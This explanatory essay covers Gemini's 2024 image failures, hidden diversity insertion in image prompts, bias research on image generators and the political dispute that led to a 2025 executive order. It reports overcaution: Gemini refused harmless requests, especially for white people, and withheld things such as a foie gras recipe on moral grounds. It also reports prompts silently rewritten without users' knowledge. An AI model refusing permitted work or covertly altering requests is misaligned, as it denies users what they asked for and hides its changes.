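# How AI ethics researchers responded to Gemini's image failures and to automatic diversity fixes

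## What Gemini did, and the problem its fix was meant to solve

In February 2024, users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, found that it drew people of colour in historical scenes where nearly everyone had been white, and that it sometimes refused to draw white people at all. Google switched off Gemini's ability to draw people three weeks after launch. Critics on the political right took the pictures as proof of an ideology at Google. AI ethics researchers, who study how AI systems harm people and how developers can prevent it, mostly blamed a crude attempt to correct a real problem. Without correction, image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, tend to show a world that is whiter and more stereotyped than the real one.

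### The images, the pause and Google's explanation

Google announced image generation for its Bard chatbot on 1 February 2024, in *Bard's latest updates*, and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. The chatbot passed the user's request, or prompt, to a separate model called Imagen 2, which made the picture.

By the third week of the month, users were posting strange results on X. The Washington Post described a viral post showing four answers to a request for a portrait of a Founding Father of America: a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial-era clothes. The same account posted images of a pope as an Indian woman and as a Black man, and of Vikings as a non-white man and a Black woman. According to The New York Times, Gemini refused another user's request for a German soldier of 1943, but when the user tried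 again with "soldier" misspelled, it returned several people of colour in German uniform. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024) said they appeared to be Black, Asian and Indigenous.

Some of these pictures are more clearly wrong than others. The Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, but The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals then in contention to be the next pope were Black Africans, and that there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. The pictures of soldiers are much harder to defend, as is a result in The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024). A reporter asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and got what looked like Black and Native American women, but the first woman in the Senate, who was white, did not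 serve until 1922.

The other complaint was about refusals. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* relayed an observation from the newsletter Stratechery that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for white men. It is hard to say how common any of this was, because the public record consists mostly of screenshots that users picked for being striking, plus a few journalists' tests that do not all agree. In one test shortly before the shutdown, a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer and a teacher, among others, and got white people.

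Google first responded on 21 February, with a statement on X that drawing a wide range of people was generally a good thing but was "missing the mark here". On 22 February, two days after the soldier pictures appeared by the count of AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024), the company paused all images of people. The fuller explanation came the next day from Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes:

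- **Tuning for a range of people.** Google had tuned Gemini to show varied people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
- **Excessive caution.** Over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended. It took harmless prompts for sensitive ones and refused them.

The tuning explains the images of soldiers and the caution explains the refusals, so fixing one fault would not fix the other. Platformer had attributed both to the rewriting of users' prompts, and much of the later argument also conflates them. Raghavan said that a user who asks for football players may well want to see a range of people, but one who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

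Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told a trade-fair audience that Google had applied a "well-intended" feature "too bluntly", and Mobile World Live reported that he expected a fix within weeks. On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff, which Albergotti (2024) printed in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. Pichai promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing. The fix took six months, and Axios reported it on 28 August in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* announced that paying subscribers would be the first to get images of people, in English, with a new image model, Imagen 3.

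### What researchers had found before Gemini

Google had a reason to want Gemini to show a range of people. Since at least 2022, researchers had been documenting *representational harm* in image generators, which is harm from how a system depicts a group, such as by stereotyping it or leaving it out. Researchers distinguish this from *allocational harm*, which is denying a group's members something concrete, such as a job or a loan. The concern is the pattern over many thousands of requests, rather than any one picture of a white male engineer, so researchers count who appears across many images.

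In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used the open image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100 images for each of ten descriptions and ten occupations, with prompts beginning "A photo of the face of". To classify the generated faces by race and gender, they used CLIP, a component of Stable Diffusion that represents images as lists of numbers. They averaged CLIP's numbers for photographs of people in each group who identified as white, Black, Asian, male or female, and assigned each generated face to the closest average. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States, and every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female.

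The results for cooks and chefs suggest that the model did more than mirror an unequal world. American cooks are more often white than American chefs, yet the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Bianchi and colleagues think the pattern follows prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. Careful wording did not reliably help. The prompt "a white poor person" still produced mostly darker-skinned faces, some of them with blue eyes.

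The study documents the amplification well for this model, although its ten occupations include several with well-known imbalances, and its percentages record how CLIP sorts faces, which may not be how people would. The claim that such pictures cause discrimination is a reasonable inference from older psychological research into other kinds of images.

*Stable Bias*, a broader 2023 study by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, compared two versions of Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL·E 2 on 146 occupations from US labour statistics. One co-author was Margaret Mitchell, who had earlier co-led Google's Ethical AI team and later became a prominent commentator on Gemini. To avoid labelling imaginary people by race, the researchers first generated 2,040 reference images from 68 prompts, which paired four gender phrases with 17 ethnicity phrases, and used software to group them by visual similarity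 into 24 clusters. They then matched the occupation images to these clusters. About 40% fell into a single cluster, whose reference images came largely from prompts for white men or for white people of unstated gender.

They also ranked the occupations by their real share of women and, separately, of Black workers, then divided each ranking into fifths. The table compares the real percentage in some of these groups with the percentage of generated images that fell into clusters associated with the words "woman" or "Black".

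| Occupations | US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Women, top fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |
| Black workers, top fifth | 22.1 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 4.5 |

DALL·E 2 did worst, even though OpenAI had already announced a fix for this problem. Luccioni and colleagues used the system through OpenAI's API and could not tell whether the company was altering their prompts. Either the API lacked the fix or the fix left a very large gap. Bianchi and colleagues saw varied skin tones and genders when they asked DALL·E for occupations, which gives some reason to suspect that the API lacked the fix.

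These figures describe systems from 2022 and 2023. The problem has since narrowed but not gone away. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark, tested eight image generators and found that all but the oldest were fairly balanced by sex but still did poorly on racial diversity.

### How diversity insertion works

The bias starts in the training data. Developers train image generators on billions of pictures and captions from the web, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the models reproduce whatever imagery most often appears with a word. Cleaning data on that scale is expensive and can backfire. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data, the filter removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which increased the bias.

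The cheaper route is a *post-hoc fix*, a correction that a developer applies after training and that leaves the data and the model as they were. *Diversity insertion* is one such fix. The system automatically adds words for race or gender to a user's prompt, usually without showing the user. Mitchell, in The Washington Post, used the example of a chef, and the process would run roughly as follows:

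1. A user types "portrait of a chef".
2. Software that sits between the user and the image model checks whether the prompt describes a person and leaves race and gender open. This one does.
3. The software appends a term, perhaps at random, and the prompt becomes "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". If the user is to get four pictures, each can have a different term.
4. The image model draws what the longer prompt describes, and the user sees only the pictures.

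The user gets a mixed set of chefs, and nothing in it is false, since a chef can be of any race. If the prompt is "a 1943 German soldier", it also mentions no race, so it passes the same check, and the software might turn it into "a 1943 German soldier who is Asian". The image model then draws that faithfully. Every step has worked as designed, but no step tests whether the time and place in the prompt already more or less settle who should be in the picture.

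Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Gemini, wrote on 21 February that Google would keep reflecting its global users in images for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical contexts "have more nuance to them". Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) suggested the obvious fix of an instruction to add no diversity terms when the subject is historical.

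OpenAI had already used this technique in DALL·E 2. On 18 July 2022 it announced a change that applied whenever a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". By OpenAI's own internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the change worked, but users soon worked it out. Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, recount how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The system had added these words to the end of the prompt without showing the user, and the image model treated them as the text of the sign.

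In New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), an OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that when a prompt asked for a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". Offert and Phan objected that this "did not fix the model but the user". Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E's safeguards had diversified its images of occupations but not much else. When asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it drew a visibly disabled person listening to someone else.

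OpenAI's next system, DALL·E 3, used a language model to rewrite prompts, which can in principle judge context before it adds anything. But OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) warned, four months before Gemini's images went viral, that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". Early versions had sometimes added people to scenes or given human traits to non-human things. OpenAI also tested several set-ups against its own standard for correct rewriting. The best scored 77.1, but OpenAI launched one that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience.

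### What outsiders could infer about Gemini

The claim that Gemini used diversity insertion is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Raghavan spoke only of "tuning", which could mean further training of a model or a change to its written instructions, and Google declined to answer questions from The Washington Post. Mitchell offered the newspaper two hypotheses. Google might have been adding terms for ethnicity to prompts, as in the chef example, or ranking finished pictures by skin tone. If Gemini made ten images for each prompt and displayed four, for instance, software could rank those with darker-skinned people first. Both would be post-hoc fixes, and Mitchell would have preferred better training data to either. She was no more definite in a later essay in Time, where she wrote that there was "likely a submodule" for showing darker skin tones.

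Ranking alone doesn't easily explain the worst images, because it can only promote pictures that the model has already drawn. Imagen 2 would have had to produce several non-white German soldiers unprompted, and one small test suggests that it did not behave that way. For Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024), a journalist asked ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, for people in medieval England and got historically plausible pictures. This suggests that the problem arose between the user and the image model, and that added words were a more likely cause than ranking. However, the journalist tried only a few prompts, and ImageFX may have had settings of its own. Ars Technica also reported that someone on X claimed to have got Gemini to describe its hidden instructions, which included inserting terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". This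 is consistent with added words but is weak evidence, since chatbots can invent such descriptions.

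## What the ethics researchers said, and where they disagreed

Google's system seems to have treated a request for a 1943 German soldier the same way as a request for a chef, whichever mechanism it used. Mitchell and Luccioni, then colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, both based their criticism on this, though both had some sympathy for what Google was attempting. Scholars disagreed more about how to fix the problem properly, and some doubted that it could be done.

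### Mitchell on foreseeable use

In an essay for Time in the same month as the images, Mitchell responded to the charge that AI ethics had caused the failure. She said Google had misapplied AI ethics, and that Gemini's developers seemed to have taken a "one size fits all" approach, which produced some refreshingly diverse pictures and some embarrassing ones.

In her view they had neglected *foreseeable use*, which means the ways that developers can expect people to use a system, including misuse and malicious use. Developers should map these uses before they release anything. Mitchell's method goes roughly as follows:

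1. Ask how people will use the planned model once it is available, and how to make it as beneficial as possible in each of those contexts.
2. Enter the uses in a chart. Mitchell's chart has one row for uses where benefit is most likely and another for uses where harm is most likely, though the harmful row may also hold useful innovations that nobody foresaw. In the remaining cells she expects mixed results.
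3. Work through the errors that the system is likely to make in each context, and deal with those that fall disproportionately on groups who face discrimination.
4. Give the system some way to identify what a user is asking for and whether to generate it.

For Gemini, Mitchell suggested, the last step could have involved checking whether a user wanted historic or diverse images, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious. In practice that might look like this:

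- **A historical request.** "A German soldier in 1943" names an army and a year. If the developers had listed historical illustration as a use, they would want the system to recognise both details and leave the prompt alone.
- **An ambiguous request.** "A pope" gives no date. The user may want a real pope from the past or an imagined future one, so the system could show a mixture or ask.
- **A malicious request.** A user wants a picture of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform to pass off as a real photograph. The system should refuse if the purpose is plain, but a novelist or a satirist might type the same words.

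Mitchell's example of malicious use was the AI-generated pornography of Taylor Swift that had recently spread online. She blamed it on the same failure to plan.

Sorting requests by purpose is the hard part, because the system often has only one line of text to go on. It can allow harmful requests or block harmless ones, and Gemini's refusals of harmless prompts were arguably the second kind of error. A check for bad intentions would therefore not have been enough. Google would also have needed to measure how often the check blocked ordinary requests.

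Mitchell thought the developers had got the third step "largely right". They had apparently foreseen that Gemini might over-represent white people in neutral or positive situations, which would amplify a white-dominant view of the world. But she objected that they had dealt with this error without first working out when it would and would not arise.

She offered two explanations. First, bias towards white people was an obvious publicity risk for Google, which was still notorious for what she called the "Gorilla Incident", when its photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. Few people were worrying about historical context. Second, she argued that people trained in social science, cognitive science or human-computer interaction tend to be better at anticipating how technology will be used, but technology companies give them less influence than engineers.

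Mitchell called the second explanation a guess, and it should be treated as one. She had founded Google's Ethical AI team and knew the company well, but she was not a neutral witness, because Google had fired her and her co-lead after they wrote a report on the risks of language models. Pichai's promise of better launch procedures fits her explanation, but it fits equally well if Google simply rushed.

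### Luccioni on time and neutrality

Luccioni gave a more technical reason for the failure in comments to Wired and the BBC in 2024. She said that image models have no notion of time, so a technique for diversifying pictures affects every image they make. An image model associates words with visual patterns. "1943" may well produce the right uniform and a grainy black-and-white look, but the model has no separate check for historical accuracy that would override the word "Asian" in the same prompt. Any such check would have to come from another part of the system.

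So far this supports Mitchell, but Luccioni also said that no unbiased model exists. If Google removes its fix, users get the model's original bias back, so leaving prompts alone is also a decision about who appears in the pictures. When The Washington Post asked Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of the open generator, for a person receiving social services, it drew only non-white people, although 63% of American food-stamp recipients were white.

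Luccioni suggested that developers might ask users how much diversity they want. This would at least make the decision visible. It would not prevent historical errors, since a user who asked for a lot of diversity among chefs could still get it among German soldiers. It would also give the choice to the person making the picture, while the representational harm may fall on other people. If most users never changed the setting, the default would matter as much as before.

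Luccioni also called Google's approach "kind of refreshing". Another critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, gave the company some credit too. In *Has Google gone too woke?*, he complained that Gemini had got the crew of the first Moon landing wrong, and called it "just lousy software". But he thought it was good that Google was trying, however ineptly, to counter the opposite bias, which he said Luccioni, Timnit Gebru and others had documented well.

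### Better data or brittle fixes

Mitchell preferred better training data to post-hoc fixes, arguing to The Washington Post that companies need not end up with racist systems if they choose their data carefully "from the start". A model trained on varied pictures of chefs would draw varied chefs without extra words in the prompt, so Google could send it a request for a German soldier unaltered. The model could then learn from the data that some subjects vary more than others.

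Other researchers also traced the failures to data. Safiya Umoja Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, told the newspaper that developers had trained these systems on a lot of "discriminatory, racist, sexist images", so the systems' failures were no surprise. Gebru, who co-led the Ethical AI team with Mitchell, later made a similar case in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). She said that the internet "represents hegemonic views", meaning those of dominant groups, and described even Wikipedia as "overwhelmingly Western and male". If she is right, developers cannot get balanced data just by choosing more reputable websites.

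Thao Phan, who studies race and gender in algorithmic culture, was much less hopeful about data. Phan, in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, called fixes such as diversity insertion "extremely brittle", but added that "they are often all that we have". She gave two reasons:

- **Retraining.** Companies have already spent heavily on training their models, and starting again is often impractical.
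- **Collection.** It is hard to find an ethical source of enough diverse faces to counter the biases of Western visual culture. Google once tried to improve its facial recognition data by offering gift cards to homeless people with dark skin in exchange for their biometric data. Companies already face criticism for taking copyrighted material, and techniques for faking realistic data were still experimental.

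Mitchell and Phan are partly talking about different moments. Mitchell's "from the start" is advice for a company about to train a model, whereas Phan describes a company that already has a model and needs to do something about it. But they also disagree about whether a company could get good enough data at all. The gift-card episode shows that Google collected data badly, not that nobody can do it well. Curation also doesn't require photographing new people, because developers can remove, relabel or rebalance pictures they already have. Phan's ethical objection applies less to that kind of curation. Her practical objection still stands, and when OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data, the gender bias got worse, which suggests that curation can be brittle too.

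In the 2024 journal version of their essay on DALL·E, Offert and Phan argue that training sets have grown too large for critics to inspect directly. Researchers search LAION, a family of very large image datasets, with a tool that runs on CLIP, so they are looking for bias with a model that has biases of its own. The best-known critique of a LAION dataset relied on this tool. Offert and Phan also cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2021 that a model's design, as well as its data, contributes to harm. They do not deny that datasets are flawed, but they worry that critics who list the missing pictures encourage developers to think that a large enough collection could be a complete picture of the world.

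This is a good reason to doubt that better data would be enough, but a weaker one to doubt that it would help. Mitchell's two proposals are probably best taken together, because better data would reduce the need for correction and an analysis of foreseeable use would show where some correction was still necessary.

### What a diverse picture can hide

Chris Gilliard, a writer and scholar who studies surveillance and technology, questioned the aim of the repair. His Atlantic essay *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* (2024) opens by asking whether there is a right way for Google's AI to create fake images of Nazis. A picture of white soldiers would also have been fake, though more plausible.

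Gilliard called Google's fix "synthetic inclusion", which he defined as "a technological sheen of diversity". Mind Matters' *Google Gemini Presents a Past That Never Happened* reproduces the passage, in which he argued that neither the chatbot nor its data will ever fully mirror reality. On his account, the system turns product developers' priorities into code that engages users, whom it does not treat equally, and a varied set of faces does not change this. Mitchell believed that a company could build a beneficial system if it gave the right people influence over it. Gilliard's argument implies that even an image generator that worked well would mainly serve its developers' priorities, and that its varied pictures could make this harder to notice.

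Offert and Phan reach a related conclusion from history. They call the images of soldiers an "undercorrection", whereas commentators usually called them an overcorrection. They argue that showing every past army as racially mixed erases the discrimination that made the correction necessary. This argument doesn't depend on their politics. Nellie Bowles, a writer for The Free Press whom Mind Matters also quotes, wished that the 19th-century Senate had looked like Gemini's version, but wanted past injustice shown accurately.

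Accuracy and concern for marginalised groups therefore require the same thing in these cases. They are harder to reconcile when a prompt is open, such as "a chef", and an accurate picture of an unequal profession would repeat the inequality. Gilliard's argument does not settle what the model should draw then. Any choice, including leaving the model as it is, reflects somebody's priorities.

### Whether context settles the right picture

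Mitchell's method and Raghavan's explanation both assume that a developer who knows the context can tell which pictures should show a range of people. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, doubt that this is always clear. They point to the musical *Hamilton*, which cast people of colour as the Founding Fathers and won public acclaim. Racial inaccuracy is therefore not always a fault, and people may sincerely disagree about when it is.

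The comparison is limited because a theatre audience knows that the casting is deliberate, whereas Gemini's users had not asked for the change and Google did not show it to them. But the example shows that the words "a Founding Father" alone don't determine what kind of image a user wants, since one user might be illustrating a textbook and another designing a poster for a school production.

Shaw and colleagues took their alternative from agonistic pluralism, the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe's theory that struggles over meaning are a permanent part of democracy. Mouffe wants institutions to channel such conflict instead of suppressing it, and opponents to treat each other as legitimate. The researchers built an image generator on this principle, which works as follows:

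1. The user types a prompt. Software identifies its main subject and searches Wikipedia for related pages.
2. The software ranks the relevant pages by how controversial they are, dividing the number of edits by the number of different editors, and keeps the top 20. A page scores highly if a few people have edited it many times.
3. A language model lists what an average person might picture, then uses the pages to write descriptions that challenge those pictures. Each has a source and a justification of the form "you may assume this, but".
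4. The user opens a description, waits three seconds for a button to accept it, and can edit the wording before generating images.

To test it, the researchers recruited 29 students from one American university. Each student chose a subject, such as World War II, Jesus or a gun owner, and made a collage of ten pictures with a plain image generator. They then tried to improve the collage with three other tools, in varying order. One showed the competing interpretations, one suggested more detailed wordings, and one inserted diversity automatically, following instructions that had allegedly leaked from DALL·E. Google's method may have differed, but the researchers found that the results of automatic insertion resembled Gemini's.

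The table gives the students' average ratings from 1 to 5. The last column gives the share of added pictures that students chose at least partly because the pictures showed an under-represented side of the subject that should be included.

| Tool | Made me rethink | Appropriate | Gave me control | Chosen for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 2.03 | 3.31 | 3.03 | 26% |
| Diversity insertion | 1.48 | 3.07 | 2.59 | 24% |
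| Suggested wordings | 1.93 | 3.93 | 3.79 | 38% |
| Competing interpretations | 2.97 | 3.83 | 3.90 | 45% |

Diversity insertion did not lead students to choose pictures for their diversity, and they felt less in control with it than with the plain generator. Several rejected its pictures as inaccurate. One said the people in its images of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked like they were from the wrong period. Another worried that pictures of racially mixed World War II soldiers could spread misconceptions, which is close to Offert and Phan's objection. The leaked instructions included a general reminder to the language model that its choices "should be grounded in reality", but this did not keep the mixed soldiers out.

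The competing interpretations did better by changing what the picture was about. A student who had chosen the signing of the Declaration of Independence first imagined white men around a table. The tool offered images based on Haiti's declaration, and the student realised that many nations have one. Another student, working on women's suffrage, hesitated to include non-white women because many American suffrage leaders had held racist views, but changed their mind after reading an interpretation about Black women who led their own suffrage organisations.

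In neither case would a Black signer of the American Declaration of Independence be accurate. Once a user has chosen an event, the historical record still limits who belongs in a realistic picture of it, as Mitchell's argument requires. The study adds that many prompts don't specify an event, and that a system may do better to offer a choice than to guess. Luccioni similarly suggested asking users, but the tool asks what they mean and also gives them reasons to reconsider.

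The evidence for this particular design is modest. The people who built the tool also ran the interviews, and the students may have favoured it because it was new. Diversity insertion may have scored poorly largely because it offered no explanations or alternatives, while the two best-rated tools gave students suggestions to read and choose from. Ratings for appropriateness and control did not differ significantly between the competing interpretations and the suggested wordings. One student called the interpretations sometimes a "home run" and "sometimes wildly off track". The interpretations also come from Wikipedia, whose biases Shaw and colleagues acknowledge and Gebru criticises. Finally, the study measured how much students reflected on a subject they had an hour to explore, and such reflection may matter little to someone who wants a picture of a chef for a menu.

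## The anti-woke reading and the scholars' answer to it

Mitchell and Luccioni traced the German soldiers to a fix that Google had applied without enough thought. Many commentators on the right thought this explanation was too lenient. Their *anti-woke reading* was that the pictures revealed a political ideology at Google, or a bias against white people, and not merely a technical error. "Woke" once meant alert to racism, but its critics now use the word for progressive politics that they think has gone too far.

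### The case against Google

The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, doubted the innocent explanation that Google had programmed Gemini to vary the people in stock images and that this had spilled over into history. His doubt came from Gemini's other behavior. Users reported that it offered pictures of Lenin but not of Hitler, and that it refused to draw groups described as white but drew other races. It would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. It withheld a recipe for foie gras on ethical grounds, yet treated cannibalism as morally complex. A setting that diversifies pictures cannot produce an answer about foie gras, so the images looked to Douthat like one symptom of a wider worldview.

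He also argued that people can laugh at a slanted search tool and use another, but Gemini's makers hope to build something far more powerful, and the slant becomes more worrying the more seriously one takes that hope.

*Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), published in The Free Press, collected former employees' accounts of Google's culture. Several said they felt discouraged from hiring white men. Engineers reportedly had to list the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. A former researcher at Google Brain, an AI laboratory within the company, said that a model reflects the people who trained it. But the best-known source, Shaun Maguire, had worked at Google's investment arm and left in 2019, years before Gemini. His account was mostly about hiring there, and the firm called it baseless.

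Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear* reports more directly on the product. People close to the project told the newsletter that the Gemini team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before launch. They said the chatbot sent each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. This model had learned from examples written by another model, which followed a diversity "preamble" several pages long. If the account is right, Gemini did use diversity insertion, and somebody at Google had set out the policy at length. However, the sources are anonymous, and the outlet was hostile to Google.

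An UnHerd columnist blamed AI ethics for Gemini's image failures, writing that Gebru had lost her job at Google but "won the argument", because the company then built a model biased against the dominant group she had criticised.

### What Google conceded

The anti-woke reading combines three claims, and they need different evidence:

- The historical images were false.
- Gemini treated white people worse than other people.
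- Google's ideology caused both faults.

Google conceded the falsehood outright and the unequal treatment in part. Raghavan admitted that Gemini had wrongly refused harmless prompts, but said Google never wanted it to refuse to depict any particular group. Pichai went a little further in a memo to staff, writing that some responses had "shown bias" (Michigan Public, 2024), though he did not say against whom in the quoted passage.

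Google's account does not support the claim about ideology. Raghavan said the company tuned Gemini because it wanted to serve users all over the world, and that it had not intended the results. Google co-founder Sergey Brin did acknowledge a political slant, but denied that anyone had wanted it. According to Block and Reingold, he told a group of entrepreneurs that Google had not fully understood why Gemini "leans left in many cases".

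### Selected screenshots and unequal refusals

Rumman Chowdhury co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and formerly led work on machine learning ethics at Twitter. In Fast Company Middle East's *Google’s Gemini AI was mocked for its revisionist history*, she asked whether the viral examples were cherry-picked. She did not think anyone could tell whether the model was biased without a large-scale analysis of many different prompts. Her objection is fair, because a user can try fifty prompts and post only the most absurd result.

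The best counter-evidence comes from a Washington Post reporter who, shortly before the shutdown, got images of white people from six ordinary prompts, including requests for a teacher and a gay couple. None of the prompts mentions race or history, and diversity insertion should have changed requests like these the most. Gemini therefore cannot have been excluding white people from all its images at that time.

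But six prompts are a small sample. Google had already said it was working on a fix, so the reporter may have been using a partly altered system. More importantly, none of the six explicitly asked for white people, and those were the requests that Gemini reportedly refused. A proper test would have sent Gemini matched prompts, such as "a white family" and "a Black family", several hundred times each and compared how often it refused each one. Google took the feature offline within days, so outsiders could not run such a test on that version.

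Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist, had a different reply. She told Fast Company Middle East that these systems are stochastic, so the same prompt can give different results each time and nobody can guarantee what they will draw. Randomness may explain why two users got different pictures, but it does not explain a consistent lean. Gemini would draw groups made up entirely of people of colour, and an opinion column excerpted by OODA Loop complained that its insistence on diversity "ran in only one direction".

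Google's own explanation has the same gap, because a model that had simply become too cautious should have refused requests for Black families as often as requests for white ones. Something in its training or instructions must have made it treat the word "white" as more sensitive. Perhaps the developers expected racists to ask for all-white pictures and trained the model to handle such requests more cautiously, but Google has not said. The unequal refusals were probably real, given the number of reports and Google's partial admission, but nobody outside the company knows how common they were.

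### Paranoia, bad software and the failed review

Phan called the angry reaction to the images "paranoid whiteness", a search for evidence that white people are victims, even in pictures that everyone knows to be fake. On her account, conspiracy-minded people took a technical error as confirmation of what they already believed. She said the reaction drew on the fear that other groups are replacing white people, which had earlier appeared in rhetoric against immigration and now appears in rhetoric against DEI. She argued that the public meanwhile paid less attention to real attacks on the work of marginalised people in AI companies.

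This may well explain why the pictures spread so fast and why some people saw a plot in them. But the critics' motives are irrelevant to whether Gemini refused to draw white couples. Phan also contrasts a woke conspiracy with a brittle technical fix, but a company can choose a brittle fix because of its values, without any conspiracy.

Marcus was answering Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, who had called Gemini an "anti-white lunatic". Marcus called it "lousy software" instead. He argued that training data mixes old photographs and films with recent material, and that current systems could not identify which of it represents the present or what a user was asking for. A sensible system, he wrote, would draw the chief executives of the 1950s differently from today's, and would ask when it was unsure.

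That explanation fits the soldiers better than it fits refusals that fell mainly on one group, and it leaves open why Google released such bad software. Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*). But if Pirate Wires' sources are right, the team already knew about the problem and would have learned little from more testing. It is harder to explain why nobody stopped the launch. Google may have been in a hurry. Staff may have been afraid to criticise a diversity measure, which would fit what the former employees told The Free Press. Or, as Mitchell guessed, managers may have feared the opposite embarrassment more. More than one of these explanations could be true, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which are.

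Two comparisons weaken the idea that Google's particular culture was responsible. First, OpenAI had been adding race and gender terms to prompts since 2022. Second, political slant in text is not unique to Google. In *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025), Fabio Motoki, a lecturer at the University of East Anglia, says that GPT-4's answers to political questionnaires matched those of the average Democrat, though OpenAI's tools leaned Republican on some topics, such as military supremacy. A defender of the anti-woke reading can reply that all of Silicon Valley shares the ideology.

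Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to fit into that reply. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok to put truth-seeking ahead of political correctness, and Grok began producing antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "mecha-Hitler". The developers' politics leaned the other way, but the correction still went much too far, which suggests that blunt instructions are a large part of the problem.

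A modest version of the claim about ideology is true. People at Google thought pictures should show a range of people, and this value shaped the product, as Raghavan more or less said. There is little evidence besides the pictures themselves for the stronger version, that they wanted to remove white people from history.

### The default, and who should set it

Both sides accept that the historical images were wrong, and both dislike hidden edits. Marcus agreed with Solana that the public should know what data these models are trained on and what hidden instructions change users' prompts. Yacine Jernite, of Hugging Face, made a similar demand in Fast Company Middle East. He suspected that Google had used a quick fix, and wanted companies to explain openly how they deal with bias, even though this would invite outsiders to challenge their choices.

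Critics of Gemini disagree about whether an image generator needs correcting at all. The National Center for Public Policy Research (2025), a conservative think tank, argued that "bias audits" and "fairness interventions" can themselves produce algorithms trained to engineer equal outcomes, which is how it defines a woke system. The column excerpted by OODA Loop, however, called Gemini's blunder understandable, because an uncorrected model may draw doctors as less diverse than they are, which might discourage Black and Hispanic children from becoming doctors.

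For *Artificial Intelligence and Portraits of 17th Century Physicists*, David Rozado, who studies political bias in language models, repeatedly asked Gemini for portraits of 17th-century physicists and got only one that somewhat resembled Newton or Galileo. He concluded that, at least in this case, Gemini put diversity ahead of accuracy. He proposed that users adjust that trade-off themselves, rather than have a "self-anointed group of elites" settle it for everyone.

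Luccioni's idea of asking users how much diversity they want is nearly the same, though it came from the other side of the argument. Kleinman reported it in *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*, with a warning about its "red flags". Rozado also saw a danger that personal settings could deepen polarisation and create extreme filter bubbles, in which people see only what suits their views. He still thought users should at least be able to choose a truth-seeking system.

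The two settings would control different things. Luccioni's question is only about diversity, while Rozado's dial runs from accuracy to social values. That dial suits the physicists but not an ordinary request for a picture of a software developer, where an uncorrected model can be inaccurate. Stable Diffusion drew software developers as far whiter than they really are, so a user who turned the dial all the way to accuracy would need a correction towards diversity.

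### From screenshots to an executive order

The anti-woke reading had reached Congress by March 2025, when the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies. The committee was investigating their past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to curb harmful and biased outputs, according to The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025).

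On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) contains all three claims of the anti-woke reading. Without naming Google, it cites a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It attributes these changes to the model having been "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". As an example of unequal treatment, it cites a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races.

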